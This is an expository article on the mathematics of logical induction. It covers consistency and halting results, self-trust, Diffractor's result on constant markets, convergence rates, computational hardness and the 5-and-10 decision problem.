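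The same argument applies to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than Γ. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns on day n to "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone are unimpressive, since a program that assumed every theory to be consistent until it found a contradiction would achieve the same. But such a program might take an extremely long time to find the contradiction in an inconsistent theory. A logical inductor does better, because if an efficient program lists only inconsistent theories, the inductor's price for "the nth theory is consistent" on day n approaches zero, however long the shortest contradictions are.

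The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" covers proofs of every length at once. It is independent of Peano arithmetic, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1, though it need not be high. In some models of the axioms, an extra, "non-standard" number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, and D never rules these models out.

The results about halting are similar. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose an efficient program lists pairs of a program and an input. If every program on the list halts on its input, the price of "the nth program halts on the nth input" on day n approaches 1, however long the programs run. If Γ proves that none of them halts, the price approaches 0. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the results cover only lists where every program halts or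 Γ proves that none does, and they describe only the limit of the prices.

The difficult case is a program that never halts although Γ cannot prove it. The limiting price of "this program halts" is then above zero. However, if none of the listed programs halts, then for every computable function f,

P_n("the nth program halts on the nth input within f(n) steps") → 0.

Γ can refute each of these sentences by running the program for f(n) steps. A logical inductor therefore learns not to expect the program to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f, though it may never rule out that the program eventually halts.

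### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems still rule out

Here □φ means "Γ proves φ". Self-trust would mean that Γ proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ expresses that the theory is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

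The self-trust theorem replaces "Γ proves φ" with "φ will have a high price" and the proved implication with an approximate inequality between prices, so it doesn't require Γ to prove anything that Löb's theorem forbids. If φ_n is a contradiction such as "0=1" and p_n is 90%, the left side of the inequality approaches zero, so the right side must as well. The market therefore comes to expect that it will not give the contradiction a price well above 90% on day f(n). This resembles a belief in its own consistency, but for each n it covers only day f(n), where f is a computable function.

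### Trust in the limit

The limiting prices P_∞ are not computable, so no deferral function reaches them. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether there is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic such that, for every sentence φ, Peano arithmetic proves that P_∞(φ) exists and is between 0 and 1, and

E_n("P_∞(φ)") ≈ P_n(φ).

Even the first condition takes some work, because the proof that prices converge assumes that the theory is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. One could add a rule to LIA that sets all prices to zero forever if D ever becomes inconsistent. The rule never takes effect, since Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limit exists. If the theory is consistent, the usual proof works, and if not, the limit is zero.

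The second condition then fails even for a sentence ⊤ that is true in every plausible world. The price of ⊤ approaches $1. But Peano arithmetic proves only that the limit of this price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, so the expected limit approaches the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is below $1. The market would therefore price ⊤ at almost $1 while expecting that price to end up lower.

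Garrabrant suggested borrowing from Demski's random theories and adding a sentence to D only if it is propositionally consistent with everything already in it. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the market is a logical inductor over some consistent theory, though not which one. An anonymous commenter tried a variant that starts adding arbitrary compatible sentences only if a contradiction appears. The argument assumed that, for all but finitely many days, Peano arithmetic can prove that the day's price is within a given distance of the limit. But a proof that prices converge does not, in general, give a day by which they are that close to the limit. The commenter later marked the assumption as false and thought the construction was probably broken.

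The same commenter sketched a proof that, for the original construction, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent makes no difference in the long run to the expected price of a sentence on day f(n). If the sketch is right, doubts about consistency affect a logical inductor's expectations about its limiting prices but not about its prices on any computable day. Garrabrant's question still seems to be open.

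## Whether the criterion asks for the right thing

In 2018 the forum author Diffractor (Alex Appel) argued in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market that uses a logical inductor's limiting prices P_∞ every day is not itself a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it. This is surprising because the limiting prices are coherent, so they look like the best beliefs anyone could hold about Γ.

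Strictly speaking, P_∞ is not a market, because a market's prices must be computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of price lists, so it still makes sense to ask whether a trader exploits this one. Diffractor's argument applies to any prices that never change, computable or not.

### A trader that exploits constant prices

The symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … do not appear in Γ, and each stands for one bit of an unknown string. Two sentences describe the possible values of the first bit, four describe those of the first two bits, and 2^m describe those of the first m bits. In every plausible world, exactly one sentence in each group is true. The trader goes through these sentences in order, buying $1 worth of the nth sentence on day n and selling it the next day. Because the prices are constant, it always gets its money back and is never down more than $1.

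The prices of the 2^m sentences in a group add up to $1, because otherwise another trader could profit from the discrepancy every day. At least one of them therefore costs 2^−m dollars or less, and a dollar buys at least 2^m shares of it. Γ cannot refute that sentence, so it is true in some plausible world. In the group for ten bits, the trader is at least $1,023 ahead in some plausible world by day 2,046. Longer strings give larger gains, so the trader exploits the market.

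A dollar's worth of shares at price p is 1/p shares, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. The trader can instead order 2^m / max(1, 2^m·p) shares, which is the smaller of 2^m and 1/p. This formula uses only the operations that traders are allowed.

For Peano arithmetic, Diffractor built the tree from sentences about consistency. A commenter pointed out that some branches of that tree are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies the consistency of a weaker one. The commenter proposed using self-referential sentences instead.

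The gains can recur in a single world. Suppose we build an infinite string bit by bit, always choosing the cheaper of the two possible continuations. The price at least halves with every bit, so the trader's net worth keeps reaching new highs in the world this string describes. Between those highs, it is usually $1 down.

This trader cannot exploit a real logical inductor, because the inductor's prices move. If a sentence is cheaper tomorrow than today, the trader doesn't get its whole dollar back, and such losses can add up. Diffractor concluded that the criterion restricts how prices approach their limit and is probably too strong. A reasoner can't skip straight to the limiting prices and still be a logical inductor, but *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that it can skip to ever sparser days.

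### Selling theorems before they are proved

A simpler trader also exploits P_∞, as one can see directly from the definition of exploitation. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and suppose again that D does not list φ_n until day 2ⁿ. The market prices every φ_n at exactly $1, as P_∞ does, and the trader sells one share of φ_n on day n. After n days its net worth in a world W is

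(1 − W(φ_1)) + … + (1 − W(φ_n)),

which is the number of these n sentences that are false in W.

The trader's plausible net worth is never negative. On day 1,000, D has listed only the first nine theorems. If nothing else in D connects the other 991, they are all false in some plausible world, and the trader is $991 ahead there. In the true world, the trader has received $1 for each share and owes $1 on each, so it has gained nothing and never will. But because its plausible net worth is bounded below and not above, it exploits the market by definition.

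D keeps ruling out the worlds in which this trader is rich. On day 1,024, for example, D lists φ_10, and the trader's $1 gain on φ_10 vanishes from every plausible world. Diffractor's trader repeatedly becomes rich in a world that D never rules out, whereas this one never makes money in any world consistent with Γ.

The argument requires that, as n grows, there be no upper limit on how many of the sentences φ_1, …, φ_n can be false together in a world plausible on day n. This condition fails if D proves every theorem within ten days, because then at most ten of the sentences are unsettled at a time and this trader can never be more than $10 ahead. It also fails if D establishes early on that at most one of the sentences is false.

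Now suppose the market prices φ_n slightly below 1, at 1 − ε_n, on day n. The trader's net worth is then the number of false sentences minus the sum ε_1 + … + ε_n. If the errors have a finite sum, the trader's losses are limited and it still exploits the market. In a logical inductor, the errors on such a sequence must therefore have an infinite sum, which rules out errors of 1/n² or 2^−n.

A trader can rule out errors of 1/n, even though their sum is infinite, by placing larger orders on fewer days. Suppose it sells k shares of φ_n on day n = 2^k and does nothing on other days. Its losses are at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = $2. If each φ_n can still be false on day n, then on day 2^k there is a plausible world in which the trader is at least k − 2 dollars ahead.

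The same method shows that no computable bound that decreases to zero can hold for the errors on theorems that D is slow to prove. The trader calculates when the bound will have fallen below 4^−k, waits until it has finished the calculation, and then sells 2^k shares, risking at most 2^−k dollars. The price of φ_n on day n still approaches $1, by provability induction.

There is a case for requiring a reasoner to keep underpricing true theorems, though it seems perverse to guard against gains that no trader will ever collect. By day 1,000, the market with prices of exactly $1 has paid $991 for shares that it cannot yet show to be worth anything, and it cannot profit on any of them. A reasoner that doesn't yet know which sentences are theorems should perhaps pay less than $1 to compensate for that risk.

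### Weaker versions of the criterion

Diffractor credits "Sam" with observing that the criterion seems to combine two requirements. The first rules out arbitrage, meaning a profit in every possible world. The second rules out severe underpricing, because a trader who buys a sentence very cheaply becomes rich in any world where it is true. P_∞ meets the first but not the second, so *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to relax the second.

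One option is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability under some suitable measure. The infinite string of cheapest continuations has probability zero under P_∞. It also can't be computed, because if a program could list its bits, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the prices of its initial segments above some positive constant. Diffractor thought it might be unreasonable to demand protection in worlds that nobody can describe.

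The other proposal is to require that the trader's net worth in some world tend to infinity. Diffractor's trader would no longer count as exploiting the market, because its net worth keeps falling back to −$1. However, a commenter sketched an argument that no constant market meets this version either. A trader buys φ_1, then "φ_1 and φ_2", then "φ_1 and φ_2 and φ_3", and so on. It spends 2^−n dollars on the nth purchase, so it spends at most $1 in total. It chooses the sentences so that the nth price is at most 2^−n, which gets it at least one share each time. If all the sentences are true, the nth purchase raises its net worth by at least 1 − 2^−n dollars. If a combination turns out to cost too much, the trader sells that one and all the later ones for what it paid and tries another sentence. The commenter left out the details of making these choices continuous, but expected them to be routine.

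One forum commenter wrote in August 2026 that they had abandoned logical induction because of Diffractor's result. Demski found the result puzzling but far from damning, since a logical inductor still comes to trust its later prices more than its current ones.

Demski also described an unpublished "weak" criterion that does admit constant markets. Roughly, a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes money, and looking rich in a succession of ever less probable worlds isn't enough. The limit of a logical inductor can meet this criterion. If the commenter's sketch is right, the weak criterion must be more permissive than Diffractor's second proposal, but it is hard to say more without a published definition.

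Demski thinks the more important change is to judge methods instead of single markets. Someone who knew in advance what D would list could write a market for it, but that would be foreknowledge, not induction. Under the "universal" criterion, a rule takes the lists D_1, …, D_n and returns the prices for day n, and it must produce a logical inductor for every deductive process. LIA satisfies this criterion.

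Demski recalled a theorem, mostly the work of Sam Eisenstat, that any rule meeting the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original criterion. If so, weakening the criterion would admit no new general-purpose methods. P_∞ is tailored to a single theory, so it is not a counterexample. For example, the limit for Peano arithmetic gives probability 1 to theorems of Peano arithmetic even if D later refutes them.

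Intuitively, something like this should hold because a rule on day n can use only what D has listed so far. D may soon rule out a world that is still plausible, but another deductive process could have published the same lists and be about to confirm that world. A rule that has to work for both processes cannot ignore gains there. If the theorem is right, the results about selling unproved theorems also apply to every general-purpose method that meets the weak criterion.

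The theorem is hard to rely on for now. Demski stated it from memory, said it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that nobody had written it up. Another forum comment describes it differently, as an equivalence between the two criteria for computable inductors, and adds that this is only approximate.

### What the criterion leaves open

While the criterion may be too strict about how prices move, it is very permissive about where they end up. Suppose φ is independent of Γ and someone wants its price to settle at 30 cents. In the construction of LIA, it is enough to add one more trader to TradingFirm, with no budget, that orders 0.3 − p shares of φ at price p. Each order is worth (0.3 − p)(1 − p) if φ is true and −(0.3 − p)p if φ is false. Giving these outcomes weights of 30% and 70% produces an average of

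0.3·(0.3 − p)(1 − p) − 0.7·(0.3 − p)p = (0.3 − p)².

MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's total gain to $1, and the other members can lose at most $2 between them in any plausible world. The extra trader can therefore never be more than $3 ahead in a plausible world. Worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible forever, so the squares (0.3 − p)² add up to at most 3 over all days. The price therefore converges to 30 cents and is off by 10 cents or more on at most 300 days. The extra trader's losses are limited too, so the rest of the proof still works and the market is a logical inductor.

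Two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic can therefore end up giving "Peano arithmetic is consistent" probabilities of 1% and 99%. For any finite set of sentences, the same method can bring the limiting prices as close as one likes to any coherent assignment of probabilities. Ordinary probability theory allows similar freedom in choosing a prior, but most mathematicians would probably think 1% unreasonable for the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

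The freedom does not extend to all sentences at once. A program can approximate P_∞ by running the market for longer and longer. If P_∞ gives positive probability to a complete world, a program can approximate that world's truth values in the same way. Most worlds are too complicated to approximate this way, so every logical inductor gives them probability zero in the limit.

Averaging two logical inductors is not safe either, because the result can be exploitable, even though the average of two coherent probability assignments is always coherent. The example with self-referential sentences showed this for two inductors, one much stronger than the other. A commenter on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* asked whether averages would be safe if each inductor withstood traders who could see the other's prices. Nobody in that discussion answered the question.

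Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* (2016) raises a related question about how far two limits can differ. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions on infinite strings of bits that forms a logical inductor over the empty deductive process, which lists nothing. Unlike LIA's prices, its probabilities obey the laws of probability every day. Garrabrant states without proof that conditioning the same universal inductor on different deductive processes gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and another for ZFC.

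Garrabrant asked whether the limits P_∞ and P′_∞ of any two universal inductors always dominate each other, meaning that there is a constant ε > 0 such that

P′_∞(σ) > ε·P_∞(σ)

for every finite string σ, and likewise with the two limits exchanged. For a single string some constant always works. If one limit gives it 99% and the other 1%, for example, ε = 1/100 is small enough. But a single constant has to work for infinitely many strings, and if none does, two reasoners that both meet the criterion could disagree by ever larger factors.

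## Running time and speed of convergence

The logical induction criterion requires prices to approach the right values but sets no deadline, and it doesn't limit how long the market can take to calculate each day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to keep the proofs clear. They did not try to make LIA fast, and they call its running time "abysmal".

### Where LIA's time goes

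MarketMaker's search is the most obvious source of running time. Suppose the combined order covers ten sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of a tenth of a cent. There are 1,001^10 possible price lists, or about 10^30. For each list, MarketMaker must calculate the trader's gain under all 1,024 ways of marking the ten sentences true or false. Every extra sentence multiplies the number of lists by about a thousand and doubles the number of cases to check for each list. The steps also have to get finer over time, because the gain MarketMaker allows halves every day.

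Budgeter makes the formulas longer. Its scaling factor contains a copy of the original order for every relevant combination of truth values, so 20 sentences can produce about a million copies. Budgeter also has to test which combinations agree with D_n, which may be a very long list.

TradingFirm then repeats this for n traders on day n, with a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget up to the limit C_n. That limit can be enormous because a trader's formula can reuse intermediate results. A short formula can start with 2, square it n times and order 2^(2ⁿ) shares. On day 10 that is about 10^308 shares, and TradingFirm would have to write out at least that many copies of this one trader.

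Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time underspecified because they leave open the order in which LIA lists traders and rational numbers. A designer could fill the list with traders that do nothing, so that active traders join only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The early days would take much less computation and the market would still be a logical inductor, but the tenth active trader would not join until day 1,000,000,000.

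No ordering can make a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic calculate its day-n prices in time polynomial in n. If a program could calculate the day-n price of χ_n ("my price on day n is below 50 cents") that quickly, an efficient trader could run it and win every bet on χ_n.

Alex Flint has written a small Python version of LIA for software engineers. Listing every efficient trader would make even a test run impractical, so the user supplies the traders, preferably with the interesting ones first. In the worked example, a trader buys one share of "Socrates is a man" when the price is below 80 cents, and its order shrinks smoothly to zero as the price nears 80 cents. The program searches for a price at which this trader does nothing and finds 80 cents. It can show each step of the construction on examples of this size, but it cannot give a meaningful probability for Goldbach's conjecture.

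### No computable deadline for theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate in advance, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor needs to recognise it.

Let P be a logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ that can represent computable functions. Suppose a function f takes a sentence φ and a positive fraction ε and returns a day number, such that

if Γ ⊢ φ, then P_n(φ) > 1 − ε for all n > f(φ, ε).

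The proposition is that f cannot be computable.

For the proof, assume that some program does compute f. Take any sentence φ and run two searches side by side:

- One search goes through all proofs from Γ. If it finds a proof of φ, it answers "theorem".
- The other looks for a whole number b and a day n such that n > f(φ, 1/b) and P_n(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b. If it finds them, it answers "not a theorem".

A program can carry out both searches, because it can check proofs and calculate both f and the market's prices.

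If φ is a theorem, the proof search eventually succeeds. The price search never gives the wrong answer, because f guarantees that the price is above 1 − 1/b on every day after f(φ, 1/b).

If φ is not a theorem, the proof search never succeeds. By non-dogmatism, the limiting price of φ is below 1, so it is below 1 − 1/b for some b. The price on every late enough day is then also below 1 − 1/b, including on days after f(φ, 1/b), so the price search finds such a day.

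The program therefore always stops with the right answer, so it decides which sentences are theorems of Γ. No program can do that for a theory of this kind, so f is not computable.

The price search has to try every b because a sentence that Γ cannot prove may still have a limiting price of 99.9 cents. A search using only b = 100 might never detect that this price is below $1.

One can at least bound the number of days on which LIA underprices a theorem after D has listed it. Suppose the kth trader on the list waits until it finds φ in D, then buys one share each day the price is 99 cents or less, with its purchases shrinking to zero as the price rises from 99 to 99.5 cents. This trader cannot lose money, so a $1 budget never restricts it, and LIA limits its winnings to 3·2^(k+1) dollars. It earns at least 1 cent on each day that the price is 99 cents or less, so there are at most 600·2^k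 such days once it has started. For k = 20, that is about 630 million days. These days need not be consecutive, and the last could come arbitrarily late.

### Changing finitely many days

There is no day by which every logical inductor must price even a single sentence such as "1+1=2" close to 1, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor.

To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues take two markets, P and P′, that differ on only finitely many days, and turn any trader T that exploits P into one that exploits P′. The new trader uses T's formulas, but replaces every reference to a price on a changed day with the price in P. Without this replacement, if T buys P_1(φ) shares of some sentence every day, and the price of φ on day 1 is 50 cents in P but zero in P′, the new trader would never buy anything. With it, the new trader makes exactly the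 same trades as T at the same prices after the last changed day. The results of the earlier trades differ by at most a fixed sum, which doesn't affect whether the trader's net worth is bounded.

The new trader has to store the old prices in its program, so this argument works only if each changed day has nonzero prices for finitely many sentences, as LIA's price lists do. Otherwise the result can fail. Take LIA over Peano arithmetic and change only its prices on day 1. Choose an easily written list of sentences ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, … and price ψ_n at $1 if χ_n is true and at zero if it is false. A program can calculate these prices, although slowly. On day n, a trader can then order

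2·P_1(ψ_n) − 1

shares of χ_n, which means buying one share if χ_n is true and selling one if it is false. By making one bet at a time, the trader exploits the changed market, because the prices on day 1 give it an infinite list of answers that it could not have calculated in time.

With finite price lists, the criterion therefore doesn't constrain any finite stretch of days, so no finite record of prices can prove whether a market is a logical inductor. A guarantee that something will happen by a specific day must be about a particular algorithm or rely on a stronger criterion.

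### Rates for particular families of sentences

We can prove a convergence rate for theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … if an efficient program lists them and D contains φ_n by day n. The proof adds one trader to TradingFirm, with no budget limit, that buys 1 − p shares of φ_n on day n, where p is that day's price. Each share gains 1 − p in every plausible world, so the purchase gains (1 − p)².

The added trader can gain at most $3, like the extra trader that steers an independent sentence to 30 cents. The squared errors therefore add up to at most 3 over all days, and their average over the first n days is at most 3/n. The root-mean-square error is at most 10 cents by day 300 and at most 1 cent by day 30,000. The added trader can never lose money, so the market is still a logical inductor.

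These sentences are the least interesting because D has already proved them. For theorems that D is slow to prove, no computable bound that shrinks to zero can hold, because of the trader that sells unproved theorems. Less seems to be known about cases in between, such as sentences whose proofs arrive after a fixed delay. Garrabrant and colleagues give no rates for calibration or for learning pseudorandom frequencies.

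*Logical Induction* describes an expected trade-off between the time an inductor spends computing each day's prices and the number of days it needs to learn, and proposes measuring it as a research problem. Filling the inductor's list of traders with idle ones makes each day's prices faster to compute but slows learning. Using only the prices from days 4, 16, 256 and so on has the opposite effect: each step takes far more computation, but the prices withstand exponential-time traders. Neither example shows what the best possible trade-off is.

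### Weaker traders and hard fixed points

A market that has to withstand only linear-time traders would be less capable but might need much less computation. The argument about χ_n would then rule out a linear-time market, but not one that runs in, say, n³ steps.

Finding the prices could still be hard, because MarketMaker can find an approximate fixed point of any continuous map from price lists to price lists that a trader's formula can express. Let g be such a map, and suppose a trader orders g(V)(φ) − V(φ) shares of each sentence φ when the prices are V. If V(φ) is 60 cents and g(V)(φ) is 70 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share and gains 4 cents if φ is true. Each sentence can earn the trader at least the square of the difference between the two prices, measured in dollars. MarketMaker allows a total gain of at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so it has to find prices that g changes by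 at most 2^(−n/2) dollars, which is about a tenth of a cent on day 20.

Problems of this kind belong to a class called PPAD, which covers certain searches where a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Another example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that researchers usually take PPAD-hardness as strong evidence that a problem has no efficient algorithm, and that under cryptographic assumptions some PPAD problems have none.

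The same difficulty arises in calibrated forecasting. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, study forecasters that assign probabilities to d possible outcomes. The calibration tests are continuous functions of the forecast, much as traders' orders in a logical market must be continuous. Hazan and Kakade prove that if a forecaster could achieve a small calibration error ε^c, for some constant c > 0, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, then randomised algorithms could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

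Hazan and Kakade's proof uses the forecaster to find a Nash equilibrium. In each round, the forecaster predicts what two simulated players will do, and each player chooses a smoothed best response to the forecast of the other's play. The forecaster then receives their choices. If its forecasts are calibrated, average play over the rounds with forecasts close to some p must also be close to p. Average play over those rounds is also close to the players' best responses to p, so p is nearly a best response to itself. Choosing a round at random and taking the players' responses to its forecast gives an approximate equilibrium with probability above one half.

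How much computation a forecaster needs depends on whether others can react to a forecast before the outcome is known. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls such forecasts leaky. If an opponent always responds to the forecast c with the outcome g(c), where g is continuous, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must mostly announce approximate fixed points of g. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) distinguishes methods that need fixed points from methods that need only a minimax calculation, which takes polynomial time. Prices in a logical market are leaky, because traders' orders and sentences such as χ_n both depend on them.

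Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variant in which traders see random truth values drawn according to the prices, rather than the prices themselves. This might avoid the need for fixed points, but they don't work out how much computation such a market would need or what it would learn.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Prices may be easy to find in a small market with simple traders, and none of the results shows that every inductor for linear-time traders must be slow. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an experiment in a limited area of reasoning, with constant-time and linear-time traders and a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They leave open whether the resulting system would learn logical patterns well.

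### Bounds of the kind known in online learning

In online learning, a forecaster makes a prediction in each round and then sees the outcome. After every round, a regret bound limits how much worse the forecaster's total score can be than that of the best method in some comparison class.

LIA has a bound of this kind on the winnings of each trader, but the limit of 3·2^(k+b) dollars is far too loose. Much of this looseness comes from TradingFirm's weights and is easy to remove. The proof needs only a finite sum when one multiplies the budgets by their weights and adds up the results. Suppose trader k with budget b has weight

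1 / (k(k+1)·b(b+1)(b+2))

instead of 2^(−k−b). The sum is then 1/2, and the trader can never be more than 1.5·k(k+1)·b(b+1)(b+2) dollars ahead. For the millionth trader with a $10 budget, the limit falls from 3·2^1,000,010 dollars to about 2×10^15.

We can still infer little about the price on a given day from a limit in dollars, because a trader may have to wait an extremely long time for D to settle its bets. Online forecasters don't have this problem, since they learn the outcome after every round.

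*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) applies the methods of logical induction to sequences of observations. An incomplete model describes only some features of a sequence, for example, that every second bit repeats the one before. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in it. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models there is a forecaster that, with probability 1, converges to every model in the collection that the true distribution satisfies. The forecasts are prices at which a group of gamblers makes no net profit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider how much computation the forecaster needs.

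Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a bound that holds after every observation. The comparison method follows the incomplete model where it makes a prediction and copies the main predictor everywhere else. Let ξ_t and ν_t be the probabilities that the main predictor and the comparison method give to the bit that actually occurs at step t. Then for every sequence and every n,

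Σ_{t≤n} ln(ν_t / ξ_t) ≤ (K + C)·ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns the main predictor's forecasts into those of the comparison method, and C is a constant that does not depend on the comparison method or the data.

Suppose K + C = 100 and every second bit repeats the one before. Each time the main predictor gives a repeated bit only 50%, the sum grows by ln 2, so this can happen at most 100 times. It can give a repeated bit 90% or less at most 657 times. The other bits can be anything, and they add nothing to the sum because both methods make the same forecasts for them. Kusum notes that Solomonoff's original predictor, by contrast, can fail to learn even this pattern.

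The drawback is that the main predictor needs a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same device. The oracle may answer at random when asked whether a probability is above a threshold that it exactly equals, which avoids the paradoxes of self-reference. Programs can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but no program can compute how close an approximation is. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a computable inductor that prices sentences before their proofs arrive.

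Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses a related open problem about a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length: given a proof of k symbols that "if P is provable, then P", how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? An explicit answer could show how long two programs must search for proofs about each other before they cooperate.

### Fixed hardware, chosen questions and old evidence

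Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, asked in 2016 how a reasoner should manage its beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and a 1 TB disk. The method must have provable guarantees, and choosing it must not require a larger computer. Logical induction doesn't solve this problem, because a logical inductor may output nonsense for longer than any real computer will last.

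The boundedly rational inductive agent, a related proposal, gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes this agent's criterion and the main result about logical inductors as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that no trader can keep beating the market. The criterion and the result both concern long-run behaviour, so neither meets Critch's requirement.

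Garrabrant and colleagues list four open problems at the end of their paper: efficiency, reasoning about mathematically impossible assumptions, concentrating on a chosen question, and learning from old evidence.

A user cannot direct LIA to work on a chosen sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. LIA works on whichever sentences its traders mention, and D publishes theorems in its own order. The user could put traders that bet on the conjecture at the front of the list, but that would not make D search for a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate algorithm that would query a partly trained inductor about which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, then choose whether to investigate those facts or train the inductor further. They call such ideas purely speculative.

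The problem of old evidence comes from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity explained the difference, and physicists counted this as strong support for his theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have considered every theory from the start and accounted for the evidence when it first arrived, so it could never discover that evidence it already had supports a new theory.

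LIA can have something like it, because new traders keep joining. A trader that joins on day 1,000 can find a pattern in the theorems D has already listed and bet that it will continue, so prices can change without new evidence. However, LIA gives the trader no credit for bets it would have won before it joined. The trader's weight depends only on its place in the list and its budget, so any use of old evidence has to happen inside the trader's program. LIA also finds its "theories" by going through every efficient program in turn, which does little to explain how a scientist comes up with a good one.

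## Making decisions with a logical inductor

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. The obvious way to build an agent around one is to use the inductor to estimate the payoff of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such an agent can fail forever at a very easy choice.

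### The 5-and-10 problem

Each day an agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Let A_n be the amount it takes on day n, and let its payoff be U_n = A_n/10, which is 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10. The agent follows the rule

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

These conditional expectations come from conditional prices just as ordinary expectations come from ordinary prices. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle on the $5, even though one would expect it to learn to take the $10.

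The trouble comes from bets about the action the agent doesn't take. A conditional bet on the $10, bought for q dollars, earns the trader 1 − q dollars if the agent takes the $10 and is void if the agent takes the $5.

Garrabrant builds the inductor much like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. Every day this trader bets that the $5 is worth 0.5 and that the $10 is worth nothing. Let q be the market's estimate for the $10. Suppose the rich trader has weight 0.98 and orders −q bets on the $10, while better-informed traders have a combined weight of 0.02 and order 1 − q bets. The total is

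0.98·(−q) + 0.02·(1 − q) = 0.02 − q,

so the market sets q at 0.02. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.02 and takes the $5. The rich trader was right about the $5, and its bet about the $10 is void. It has lost nothing and the better-informed traders have won nothing, so the next day starts with the same wealth and the same prices.

This market still meets the logical induction criterion. The better-informed traders profit only in worlds where the agent took the $10. D rules out those worlds once it lists the day's choice, which Garrabrant assumes happens by the next day, so the traders' plausible gains never accumulate. The theorem on closure under conditioning doesn't help either, because it covers only assumptions consistent with Γ, and Γ refutes "A_n = 10".

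In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out a remedy for this example. The theory can quickly prove "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1". If the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and obeyed propositional logic every day, it would have to value the $10 correctly. But people want an inductor for decisions whose consequences the agent cannot prove in time, and this remedy does not help with those.

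Agents that rely on proofs instead of prices can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that searches for a proof that the $5 leads to more money than the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If S has a proof, then with enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's theory can reproduce this argument, so it proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

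### Exploration and its costs

One remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then. Garrabrant adds two clauses to the agent's rule, for some small fraction ε:

- if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the $5
- if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the $10.

With ε = 1%, the agent takes the $10 whenever the market assigns a probability below 1% to its doing so. The market cannot predict these days reliably, for the same reason that it cannot predict χ_n. Bets on the $10 now sometimes count, and the rich trader loses 98 cents on each of these that it sold for 2 cents. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down. The agent learns to take the $10, and the share of days on which it takes the $5 keeps returning to ε or below.

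The agent has to actually explore. A commenter suggested adding traders that would keep the market's probability for each action above ε. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10 on some days. Ordinary doubt about one's own behaviour isn't enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, regardless of what the right path is like.

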